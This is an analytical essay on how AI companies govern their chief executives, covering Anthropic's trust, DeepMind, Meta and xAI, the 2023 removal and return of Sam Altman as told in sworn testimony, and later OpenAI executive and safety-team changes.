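Anthropic's shareholders have always had some power to override the trustees. A supermajority of shareholders could act as a check on them, and the required share of votes would rise as the technology became more powerful, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's outside lawyers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

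The charter that loops examined contained no such override. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. Any way of removing the trust's power without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote in early October.

The listing changed who holds the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who covers AI companies, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders vote through Class E shares, which have no economic value and count only on certain matters.

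If Mowshowitz is right, the chief executive's co-founders and staff can overrule the people who supervise him. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back in November 2023, whereas Anthropic's employees could support theirs by voting. They could also protect the trust by refusing to support the founders. Their choice would depend largely on whether they feared for their shares or for the company's mission, and on whose account of the dispute they heard first.

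#### Whom an unhappy executive could call

Daniela Amodei, who chairs Anthropic's board, is also the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. She sits on the nominating committee, which Nasdaq's rules ordinarily reserve for independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The chair is normally an obvious person to approach about the chief executive, but an Anthropic executive with a complaint about Dario Amodei would do better to try Hastings, the lead independent director, or the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell.

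The trustees are another possibility, and their lack of a financial stake should make them easier to approach about a profitable but dangerous product. But they may find it hard to judge a technical complaint. According to the filing, the trust is meant to include AI safety expertise, but the four trustees in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

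#### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for testing and securing models as they become more dangerous, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying it out. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the officer approved training and release decisions, received staff reports of possible breaches, and had to notify the board promptly of any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, and the officer's duties may have changed.

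The duty to notify gave the officer a route to the board, because the chief executive had no say in whether directors heard about a serious breach. This route was narrower than a bank risk officer's, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the policy, and the officer had no equivalent duty to report that danger. The 2024 policy also did not reserve the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal for the board.

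The officer's standing has so far come instead from being a co-founder with a say in how the company's votes are cast. Sam McCandlish held the post first and Jared Kaplan took over in 2024. Both are co-founders and initial members of the company that holds the Class F share. A chief executive would find it awkward to dismiss someone who helps decide how 50.1% of the votes are cast. But as a co-founder, the person who judges whether a release is safe also has a large financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million shares and that a block of 846.8 million is about 5% of the total. On those figures each founder owns about 1.4%, worth some $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would still leave about $4 billion.

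Fama and Jensen's distinction between managing decisions and controlling them applies here too. An officer who approves releases and then checks whether the company followed its own policy is partly checking their own work. A successor who was not a founder would depend less on the company's fortunes and be much easier to dismiss.

### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years afterwards trying to win back some independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they wanted a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, on the grounds that no single company should control very powerful AI. The talks failed, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021.

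DeepMind was in a weak position to bargain because it had already sold itself to Google and depended on it for money and computing power. Public officials had a legal duty to protect the charitable purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit, but DeepMind's founders had no such protection in their negotiations.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, became head of the combined unit, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The head of the unit is a manager at Google, and the chief executive would not need approval from a separate AI oversight board to replace them.

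The February 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigned reviews of dangerous capabilities to internal councils. Their members are managers and specialists, who may understand a model far better than an outside director would but are not independent of the people who want to release it. A dispute the councils could not settle would go up through management, and would reach Alphabet's directors only if someone senior chose to take it to them. Those directors also oversee Alphabet's search, advertising and cloud computing businesses. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholders' votes, so they largely decide who sits on the board.

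### Meta and xAI

At Meta and xAI, the founder is also the chief executive and controls the election of the directors. Founders usually achieve this with two classes of shares, one of which carries extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 13% of a company's shares and has ten votes for each, while everyone else has one. Of every 100 shares, the founder's 13 carry 130 votes and the other 87 carry 87, so the founder has

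130 ÷ (130 + 87) = 60% of the votes.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chair, is in roughly this position. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites his super-voting shares as part of a wider pattern. Meta's board could legally dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to elect a board that would reinstate him. This gives directors little reason to try to dismiss him, and gives other executives little reason to bring the board a complaint about him.

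xAI is no longer a separate company with its own shareholders. It began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, and in February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it. SpaceX listed its shares in June. Musk is its chief executive and had held a large majority of its votes for years before the listing. An xAI researcher who is worried about a model would now have to interest directors who also oversee rockets and satellites, and who could not easily act against Musk if they agreed.

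Investors have not obviously suffered from arrangements like these. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. Selection could explain the gap, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes.

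### The companies compared

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Who reviews safety | Safety executive with a route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board | The company's board, whose members the Foundation can replace | The SSC, which can halt releases | None named in the 2025 terms |
| Anthropic | The trust elects a majority; the founders' share largely decides the rest | The board | A board committee and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for serious breaches of the policy (2024 version) |
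| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders; two founders hold about half of the votes | Google's chief executive can replace the head of the unit | Internal councils | None known |
| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace | Managers; no known board committee for AI safety | None known |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders; Musk controls the vote | SpaceX's board, if it can act against Musk | Managers; no known board committee for AI safety | None known |

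Of the five companies, OpenAI gives its directors the clearest power to stop a release, and Anthropic most clearly requires an executive to tell directors when something has gone wrong. A company could adopt both provisions. It could also require the board's approval before the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety, as the largest American national banks must do for their risk officers. None of the five appears to have publicly promised to protect its head of safety in this way.

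## Sworn testimony: the removal and return of Sam Altman in 2023

In November 2023, a nonprofit board that chose its own members still controlled OpenAI. On 17 November, four of the board's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later, although no shareholder or court had overruled them, they agreed to take him back, and three of the four gave up their seats.

Much of the best evidence about this episode comes from a lawsuit on a different subject. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the charity he had helped fund. Before the trial, lawyers recorded sworn interviews, called depositions, with most of the people involved in Altman's removal. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in the spring of 2026 and took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late,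 according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jurors did not decide whether Altman had misled his board.

All the main witnesses had interests of their own. The former directors were defending a decision that had led to most of them losing their seats, and Altman was defending his reputation and his job. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, still owned about $7 billion in OpenAI shares, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Both gave him a reason to protect the company, which makes his criticism of Altman more believable. But he went on to found a rival AI company, as did Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time.

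### How the directors heard about Altman

Murati apparently took her complaints to Altman first. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which became a trial exhibit, she wrote that constant panic about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). She also asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly so that she did not hear them from others. These criticisms sought changes in how Altman managed, not his removal. Under oath she stood by them and described them as "completely management related".

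Sutskever wanted a new chief executive. He had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In his October 2025 deposition, he said he had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023. That left Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at the company, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The outsiders had three of the six votes, so they needed an insider's vote to remove Altman.

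Toner testified that Sutskever made the first approach, according to courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Sutskever then talked to all three outside directors. He recalled that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots to support his claims. In a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). He also wrote that Altman undermined his executives and set them against each other. He sent the board a second, similar memo about Brockman. Accounts of the material's length differ, possibly because some count both documents.

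Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots. She also supplied some of the stories, at least one of which she had heard from someone else. Sutskever wrote, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it, and testified that he fully believed what Murati told him. In the memo he suggested several people for the directors to question, but he did not know whether they ever did.

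The directors also heard from Murati in person. Field reported Toner's testimony that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially furthered the board's own. Fortune (2024), citing the New York Times, wrote that the board had relied partly on Murati's criticism to force Altman out. In her testimony, Murati objected to Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). So the directors had two informants, but much of what Sutskever told them had come from Murati.

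Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outsiders, by disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He testified that he had not sent it to Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner similarly said in a 2024 podcast, though not under oath, that the directors had acted in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board once he suspected something.

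### What the directors had seen for themselves

The outsiders also had grievances unrelated to the memo. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board beforehand, and Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". According to Robertson and colleagues, Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the entire board had expressed extreme concern about it. Zilis has four children with Musk, which is a good reason to treat her evidence with caution, but she and Toner agree on this point.

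According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, Toner later learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review risky models before release. Field and Lopatto (2026), in a live blog of the trial, summarised testimony that Altman had also not been entirely candid with the directors about his interest in OpenAI's start-up fund. Altman testified that he had held the position in the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received any money from it.

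In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI. Altman told her he was concerned about it at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. According to the testimony, he also told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should leave the board, which that director denied. If this is right, Altman misquoted one director to another in a way that could have changed the board that supervised him. But Sutskever testified that he found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and that at one point he too had supported Toner's departure. He later voted with her to remove Altman.

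The most specific allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model. Toner testified that the company released it in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she replied "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, another executive, and his version did not match Altman's.

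But Murati also said that she had made sure the model went through the review, as a precaution. She and Toner seem to have been talking about the same model, and if so, one of them is mistaken about whether the review took place. Sutskever, who had put the episode in his memo, admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the review had happened. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". The disagreement matters a good deal for the quality of the directors' information, because part of their job was to check the safety of releases. It matters less for Altman's honesty, since he could have misreported the lawyers' view either way.

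Several incidents together led the board to remove Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner cited "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. In a deposition reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board that gets most of its information from the chief executive can do little supervision once it has such doubts. This is a serious defence of the decision, even if no single incident was a firing offence.

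### Five days in November

The four directors signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to Field. It named Murati as interim chief executive. Brockman described the next steps in a public post on Friday night. Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday evening to arrange a talk at noon on Friday, and Altman joined a video call where the whole board except Brockman was present. Sutskever texted Brockman at 12:19, and on a call at 12:23 Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat but keeping his job as president. OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time. Brockman, who had chaired the board until that day, resigned within hours.

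The directors wrote in the announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. Sutskever testified that they had chosen those words carefully, according to Lopatto's live blog (2026). Altman testified that they told him no more than this, even on the call. He warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop it (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

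Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computers, testified that he had no warning of Altman's removal. He said one of the directors should have contacted him first, and that he could not get clear answers from them afterwards. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned". According to press reports at the time, venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI also pressed for Altman's return that weekend, and some considered suing.

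By Saturday the two sides were talking about his return. Altman testified that the directors started the talks and that "they asked me to come back the next morning", the Daily Journal reported. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. He said he was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were a lot more supportive. Toner confirmed that they had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive, and said she had thought the option worth considering. Sutskever said the talks with Anthropic ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

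The directors also met OpenAI's other executives, who told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever said Toner replied that it would be consistent, and that she put it even more directly than that. Her answer is defensible for a charity whose purpose is safe AI, not the survival of a particular company. But it was probably a very bad thing to say to people whose jobs and shares depended on that company. McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

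On Sunday the directors lost their interim chief executive. Murati's text messages suggest that she had rehired Altman, or tried to, and she told him she was hoping that Nadella could help undo the decision. She and Altman exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours, according to Field. When he asked her how the talks were going, she replied: "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." She told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. (Field gives the time as about 2:30 on Monday morning. But Murati was still expecting the directors to appoint a new chief executive, which press reports put on Sunday evening in San Francisco, so the timestamps may come from another time zone.)

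The new chief executive was Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. He said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and he promised an investigation. Shortly before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. Microsoft soon offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI.

The staff letter came out on Monday 20 November. Its signatories threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. The number of signatories grew quickly to more than 750, according to Field, when OpenAI had about 770 employees. Murati's name came first. The signatories complained, among other things, that the board had replaced her as interim chief executive "against the best interests of the company". According to Toner, Murati had not wanted the job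 unless the board could "legitimize" its decision.

Sutskever signed too, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. At the trial he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last throw in American football, and said he had feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI. He did not disown the memo. WIRED reported that he testified that an environment where executives lack correct information does not help in reaching "any grand goal", and that he criticised his fellow directors for haste, inexperience and accepting poor legal advice.

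Without Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had a majority, holding three of the four seats left after Altman and Brockman were off the board. They held out through Monday and most of Tuesday. At about ten o'clock that night, some 106 hours after the video call, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former joint chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member to stay on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Brockman also got his job back, but neither he nor Altman regained his board seat at first.

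Microsoft's influence on the new board is harder to determine. According to WIRED, Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, and the Microsoft group vetoed at least two of them. He described their input as suggestions. Only one of the 14, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, ever joined the board, in March 2024. Microsoft received a nonvoting observer seat, which it gave up in the summer of 2024.

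### Altman's side

In court, Altman spoke of "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason the directors dismissed him. They were discussing his return within a day, which is odd if they thought him untrustworthy, although people under enough pressure will negotiate with someone they don't trust.

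Altman has a much better case on the process, because Toner conceded the facts. The directors had not let him or Brockman give their side, looked at either man's personnel file, or asked Microsoft, other investors or customers for their views. Altman had not seen the memo, so he could not say which of its stories were wrong. At least one of the stories had passed through several people before it reached the directors.

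Altman testified that he was angry and initially did not want to return, but was "willing to run back into the burning building to try to save it". One of his conditions was that the old board be replaced by a stable one that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This was a reasonable request after such a week, but it meant that the chief executive helped set the terms of his own supervision. Taylor testified that Altman had since been forthright with him and the other directors. Murati testified that her problems with Altman had persisted after his return, and that he told people what they wanted to hear.

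Toner publicly defended the decision a few weeks after it failed. Fortune (2023) reported that she told the Wall Street Journal the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI" and accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman. One of the company's lawyers had told her that the directors might be breaching their duties if OpenAI collapsed. At the trial, Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom they were paying $1,500 an hour. He testified that a board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, and that incomplete information from a chief executive is unacceptable. His testimony supports the general principle but not the decision to remove Altman, because he was assuming that Musk's lawyers had their facts right.

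### The WilmerHale review

As part of the deal for Altman's return, OpenAI agreed to an investigation. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

- a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to his removal;
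- the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal";
- their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers;
- they had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not expected the removal to destabilise the company.

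On the same day OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board, along with Desmond-Hellmann and two other new directors.

The main criticism of the review is that OpenAI did not publish the full findings. Zilis testified that she found it "more concerning than anything else" that the investigators had not, in her view, told the public what really happened. The published summary confirms that trust broke down but does not identify who was at fault. It also omits any conclusions WilmerHale reached about the start-up fund or GPT-4 Turbo. The staff, who had been angry about the process in November, did not get much of an explanation in March either.

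Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, were also in an awkward position. They had become directors through the same agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. This doesn't show that they influenced the result, and Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. The published findings about the process, at least, closely match what Toner and Sutskever later said under oath.

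The finding about safety seems harder to reconcile with Toner's testimony that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. Both can be true, since the directors may have objected to being misinformed about safety reviews without believing that any particular product was dangerous. But for a board with a safety mission, those two concerns are closely related.

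### Why the removal failed

Altman may have returned because the board's evidence was too thin, its preparations were too secret, its public explanation was too vague, or the directors had no power over the money and people that OpenAI needed.

The evidence was certainly thinner than 52 pages suggests. In the earlier worked example, an alarm from a disinterested officer had a 64% chance of being right. If a second officer with the same record raises the alarm independently, the chance rises, on the same invented figures, to

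(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 97%.

If the second officer is only repeating the first, the figure stays at 64%. Sutskever's memo was somewhere between these cases, and the directors' own experiences added to it. With a few telephone calls, for instance to Lightcap and Kwon, the directors would have learned how much of the memo to believe.

The staff had not seen any of the evidence, so the fact that it was thin cannot explain why they rebelled. It probably mattered indirectly, because directors who are unsure of their examples, or who want to protect the person who supplied them, will be reluctant to publish any. Toner complained that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced their decision.

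Secrecy is a better explanation, though the directors faced a dilemma. Sutskever had worked with Altman for eight years and was in a good position to judge what he would do. If Sutskever was right, openness might have prevented a vote. Keeping quiet let the directors remove Altman on Friday but left them unprepared for Saturday. Microsoft had no reason to back them, and Murati, their interim chief executive, had apparently not understood that she would have to defend the decision. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The remark is unkind, and it also reflects badly on the directors, who had built their plan around Murati without making sure she would support it in public.

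People who agree on little else gave similar testimony about the board's failure to explain its decision. Altman said the directors refused to explain. Nadella said he never got clarity. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, said the board "wasn't transparent" and had not followed a process people could trust. Employees were left with the story of an evil coup, which they were reportedly hearing from Altman and Brockman. Fewer of them might have believed it if Friday's announcement had included three concrete examples.

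A better explanation from the board probably would not have been enough to prevent Altman's return, judging by what Sutskever and Murati did. Few people at OpenAI can have known the directors' reasons better, since Sutskever had written many of them down and Murati had provided the screenshots. By Monday both had signed a letter demanding Altman's return because they had decided that OpenAI would fall apart without him, though neither had decided that the criticisms were wrong. This isn't conclusive, because they were reacting to the threat of mass departures, which a better explanation might have reduced.

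Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. On Friday an employee who objected to the dismissal could resign and look for work, but by Monday almost the whole staff could keep their colleagues and their boss by moving to Microsoft. Many also had money at stake. According to press reports, the crisis had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Not everyone who signed supported Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

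The directors could appoint whomever they liked to run OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work there. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits this case unusually well. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which seems to have been the most damaging mistake of the week. On balance, the directors' lack of power over money and talent best explains why they lost, while their secrecy and their failure to explain the removal help explain why it took only five days.

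### Whether a formal reporting line would have helped

A right to report to directors is of little use to someone who expects them not to act. As a director himself, Sutskever had something better than a reporting line. He could speak to the other directors whenever he liked, and Altman alone could not take away his vote. He still waited about a year because he thought most of the board would side with Altman.

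Murati had no seat on the board and reported to Altman. One part of Sutskever's memo was headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Whether or not that charge was fair, an executive in her position might fear retaliation and prefer to pass screenshots to a colleague. If she had also reported to the board, she could have taken the complaints she wrote down in September 2022 directly to the directors, 14 months before the removal. They could then have asked Kwon about the safety review while it was still recent, and raised the complaints with Altman one at a time.

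That might have led to a smaller remedy than dismissal, such as a formal warning or a rule that Altman tell the board about major releases, or it might equally have led to nothing. According to Sutskever, the 2022 board was friendlier to Altman, and Zilis testified that the whole board was upset about the ChatGPT release. Altman later had further disputes with the directors about candour, so their displeasure does not seem to have had much effect.

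A reporting line would have helped the directors less once the weekend began. It would not have given them computers or influence over the staff. It could have made Murati more willing to say publicly what she had told them in private. If she had done so on Friday afternoon, as interim chief executive, it would have helped them more than the memo did. But her protection would have ended on Tuesday night, when she would have begun answering to a new board. One of Altman's conditions for coming back had been that its members would work with him.

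## Press reports of executives in conflict with their chief executives

Several of OpenAI's 2023 leaders testified under oath in the Musk trial. For most later conflicts between AI executives and their chief executives, the public has only news reports, usually based on anonymous sources. These sources may well be truthful, but they choose what to disclose, and readers cannot tell what they hope to gain.

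### Sarah Friar's doubts about going public

Early in 2026, Altman wanted to take OpenAI public as soon as the fourth quarter. He was also planning to spend an estimated $600 billion on servers, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*. On the first weekend of April, Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati of The Information reported that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had doubts about both plans.

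Zitron quotes their article at length in *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*. Friar had told colleagues that she didn't think OpenAI would be ready to list in 2026, because it still had procedural and organisational work to do and its spending commitments were risky. She was not yet sure that it needed to buy so many servers, or that its revenue, whose growth was slowing, would support the commitments.

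All of this comes from one person who had spoken to Friar. That person could have been a colleague worried about the company, an opponent of Altman's, or someone speaking with Friar's approval. Many outlets then repeated the story, which added no evidence. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI CFO reportedly questions Altman's $600 billion spending and 2026 IPO timeline* (2026) noted that the dispute rested on third-party reporting, not on any company statement. Zitron, a persistent critic of OpenAI, suggested that Friar had seen something worrying in the accounts, though he admitted he was "entirely guessing".

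The claim that Altman left her out of meetings is easier to assess, because anyone in the room could see that she was missing, though they could not be sure why. One of the meetings was with a major investor about buying servers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rift* (2026). The Information called her absence from one meeting "notable and awkward", as quoted in Nusca's *Things are getting weird on OpenAI's leadership team* (2026).

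Friar gained responsibilities from one superior, Fidji Simo, within days of the report that another was shutting her out. Simo, to whom Friar had reported since August 2025, was about to take several weeks of medical leave. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* describes the memo in which Simo divided oversight of business and operations among Friar, the strategy chief Jason Kwon and the revenue chief Denise Dresser.

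Business Chief's *Why are OpenAI's Executives Divided on its IPO?* reports that Friar and Altman answered The Information through a shared spokesperson, who said they were "fully aligned". A joint statement makes it hard to know what Friar would have said alone. She was not against a listing in principle. Business Chief quotes her on the advantages of going public, such as easier access to debt markets, and on computing power as "the big competitive weapon". If The Information's source was right, she objected to the date and the scale.

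The planned listing date then moved to roughly when Friar had reportedly wanted it. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents in June. On 19 August Friar told a staff meeting that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if business went well, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. 金融界's *消息称OpenAI首席财务官告知员工：公司最迟将于2027年上市* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting, reports that she called the listing a milestone and another way to raise money, and said that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it plenty of room.

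Three weeks later, Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO on the record. He told Fortune that it would be an ill-advised moment to go public "given everything happening with safety" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Estrada also writes that Friar will play a leading role in the listing.

Altman gave a different reason for waiting, and OpenAI's finances might have forced a delay whatever Friar thought, so the delay does not show that she won the argument. Her reported doubts about spending look reasonable in hindsight. By early December OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, against the $25 billion it had planned in February, and its annualised revenue of about $50 billion was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. These figures come from press reports that Lichtenberg (2026) summarises in *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg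 Brockman on going public*.

Friar was still finance chief in December, and still cautious. OpenAI had sold $8.2 million of advertising on one peak shopping day, a rate of about $3 billion a year, but she told a conference that she did not want to "oversell it". Simo, Lightcap and Dresser had all left by then, and none of them had a publicly reported dispute of this kind with Altman. This small sample does not suggest that executives lost their jobs for disagreeing with him about money.

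### Why a finance chief needs the directors before a listing

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. The chief executive, the finance chief, the head of accounting and a majority of the directors sign it. (A confidential draft, like the one OpenAI submitted in June, needs no signatures.) If the statement misleads investors, everyone who signed it and every director can be personally liable. Their main defence is that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was accurate.

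Friar would therefore have to vouch for a description of OpenAI's server contracts. If Altman had negotiated some of them without her, she would have to investigate those contracts or rely on his account. The directors would face the same choice but know less about the business, so it is in their own interest to ask her privately whether she has seen everything she needs.

The natural place to ask is the audit committee, a group of independent directors that hires the outside auditor and reviews the accounts. Once a company is listed, its finance chief and chief executive must certify each quarterly report, and must also certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls and any fraud involving managers. This gives a finance chief a legal reason to speak to directors even when the chief executive would prefer otherwise,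 but it does not give the committee the power to approve the finance chief's dismissal.

Simo ran the applications business, which included ChatGPT and produced much of the company's revenue. Having Friar report to Simo created a problem because Friar had to test the company's revenue forecasts. Friar still had access to the directors, since the chair of the audit committee could call her.

None of these accounts establishes whether OpenAI's directors knew of Friar's doubts in the spring of 2026, which would be the most useful fact to know. If they did, the board may have worked well and helped to delay the listing. If the directors learned of her doubts from The Information, neither Altman nor Friar had told them about a serious disagreement over the company's largest expense.

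### Safety moves further from the chief executive

When the leaders of OpenAI's "superalignment" safety team resigned in May 2024, the company moved their researchers into its main research arm. Holmes, a reporter at The Information, wrote that the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman.

In late March 2026, Altman told staff that he would no longer directly oversee the safety and security teams, so that he could concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres, according to The Information. Oversight of safety probably passed to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, who by July was announcing whom the safety teams would report to. It is less clear who took over security.

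Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left OpenAI that July. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led safety systems since 2024. Zeff, reporting for WIRED, saw a memo from Chen that placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

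Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster than before, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He also told WIRED that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This has some merit, because a safety team that works alongside the researchers can change how they train a model, instead of first seeing it a week before release, when the team can do little except object.

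The drawback is that one person now answers for both getting research done and checking whether the results are safe. Fama and Jensen would give those jobs to different people, and the EU's Code of Practice also calls for separating them. OpenAI could comply with the Code by giving the monitoring role to someone other than Glaese, but her title combines the two jobs.

The change also lengthened the route to the board. As an invented example, suppose that each manager passes four out of five awkward findings upwards. If the head of safety answers directly to the chief executive, one person stands between them and the directors, and 80% of the findings arrive. If the findings go through Glaese, Chen and Altman, the share falls to

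0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%.

In practice, managers vary in how much news they filter, and the directors have other sources, including the staff reports that SB 53 requires. Still, to keep hearing as much as before, the board would have had to add a direct channel when Altman stepped back. OpenAI has not announced one.

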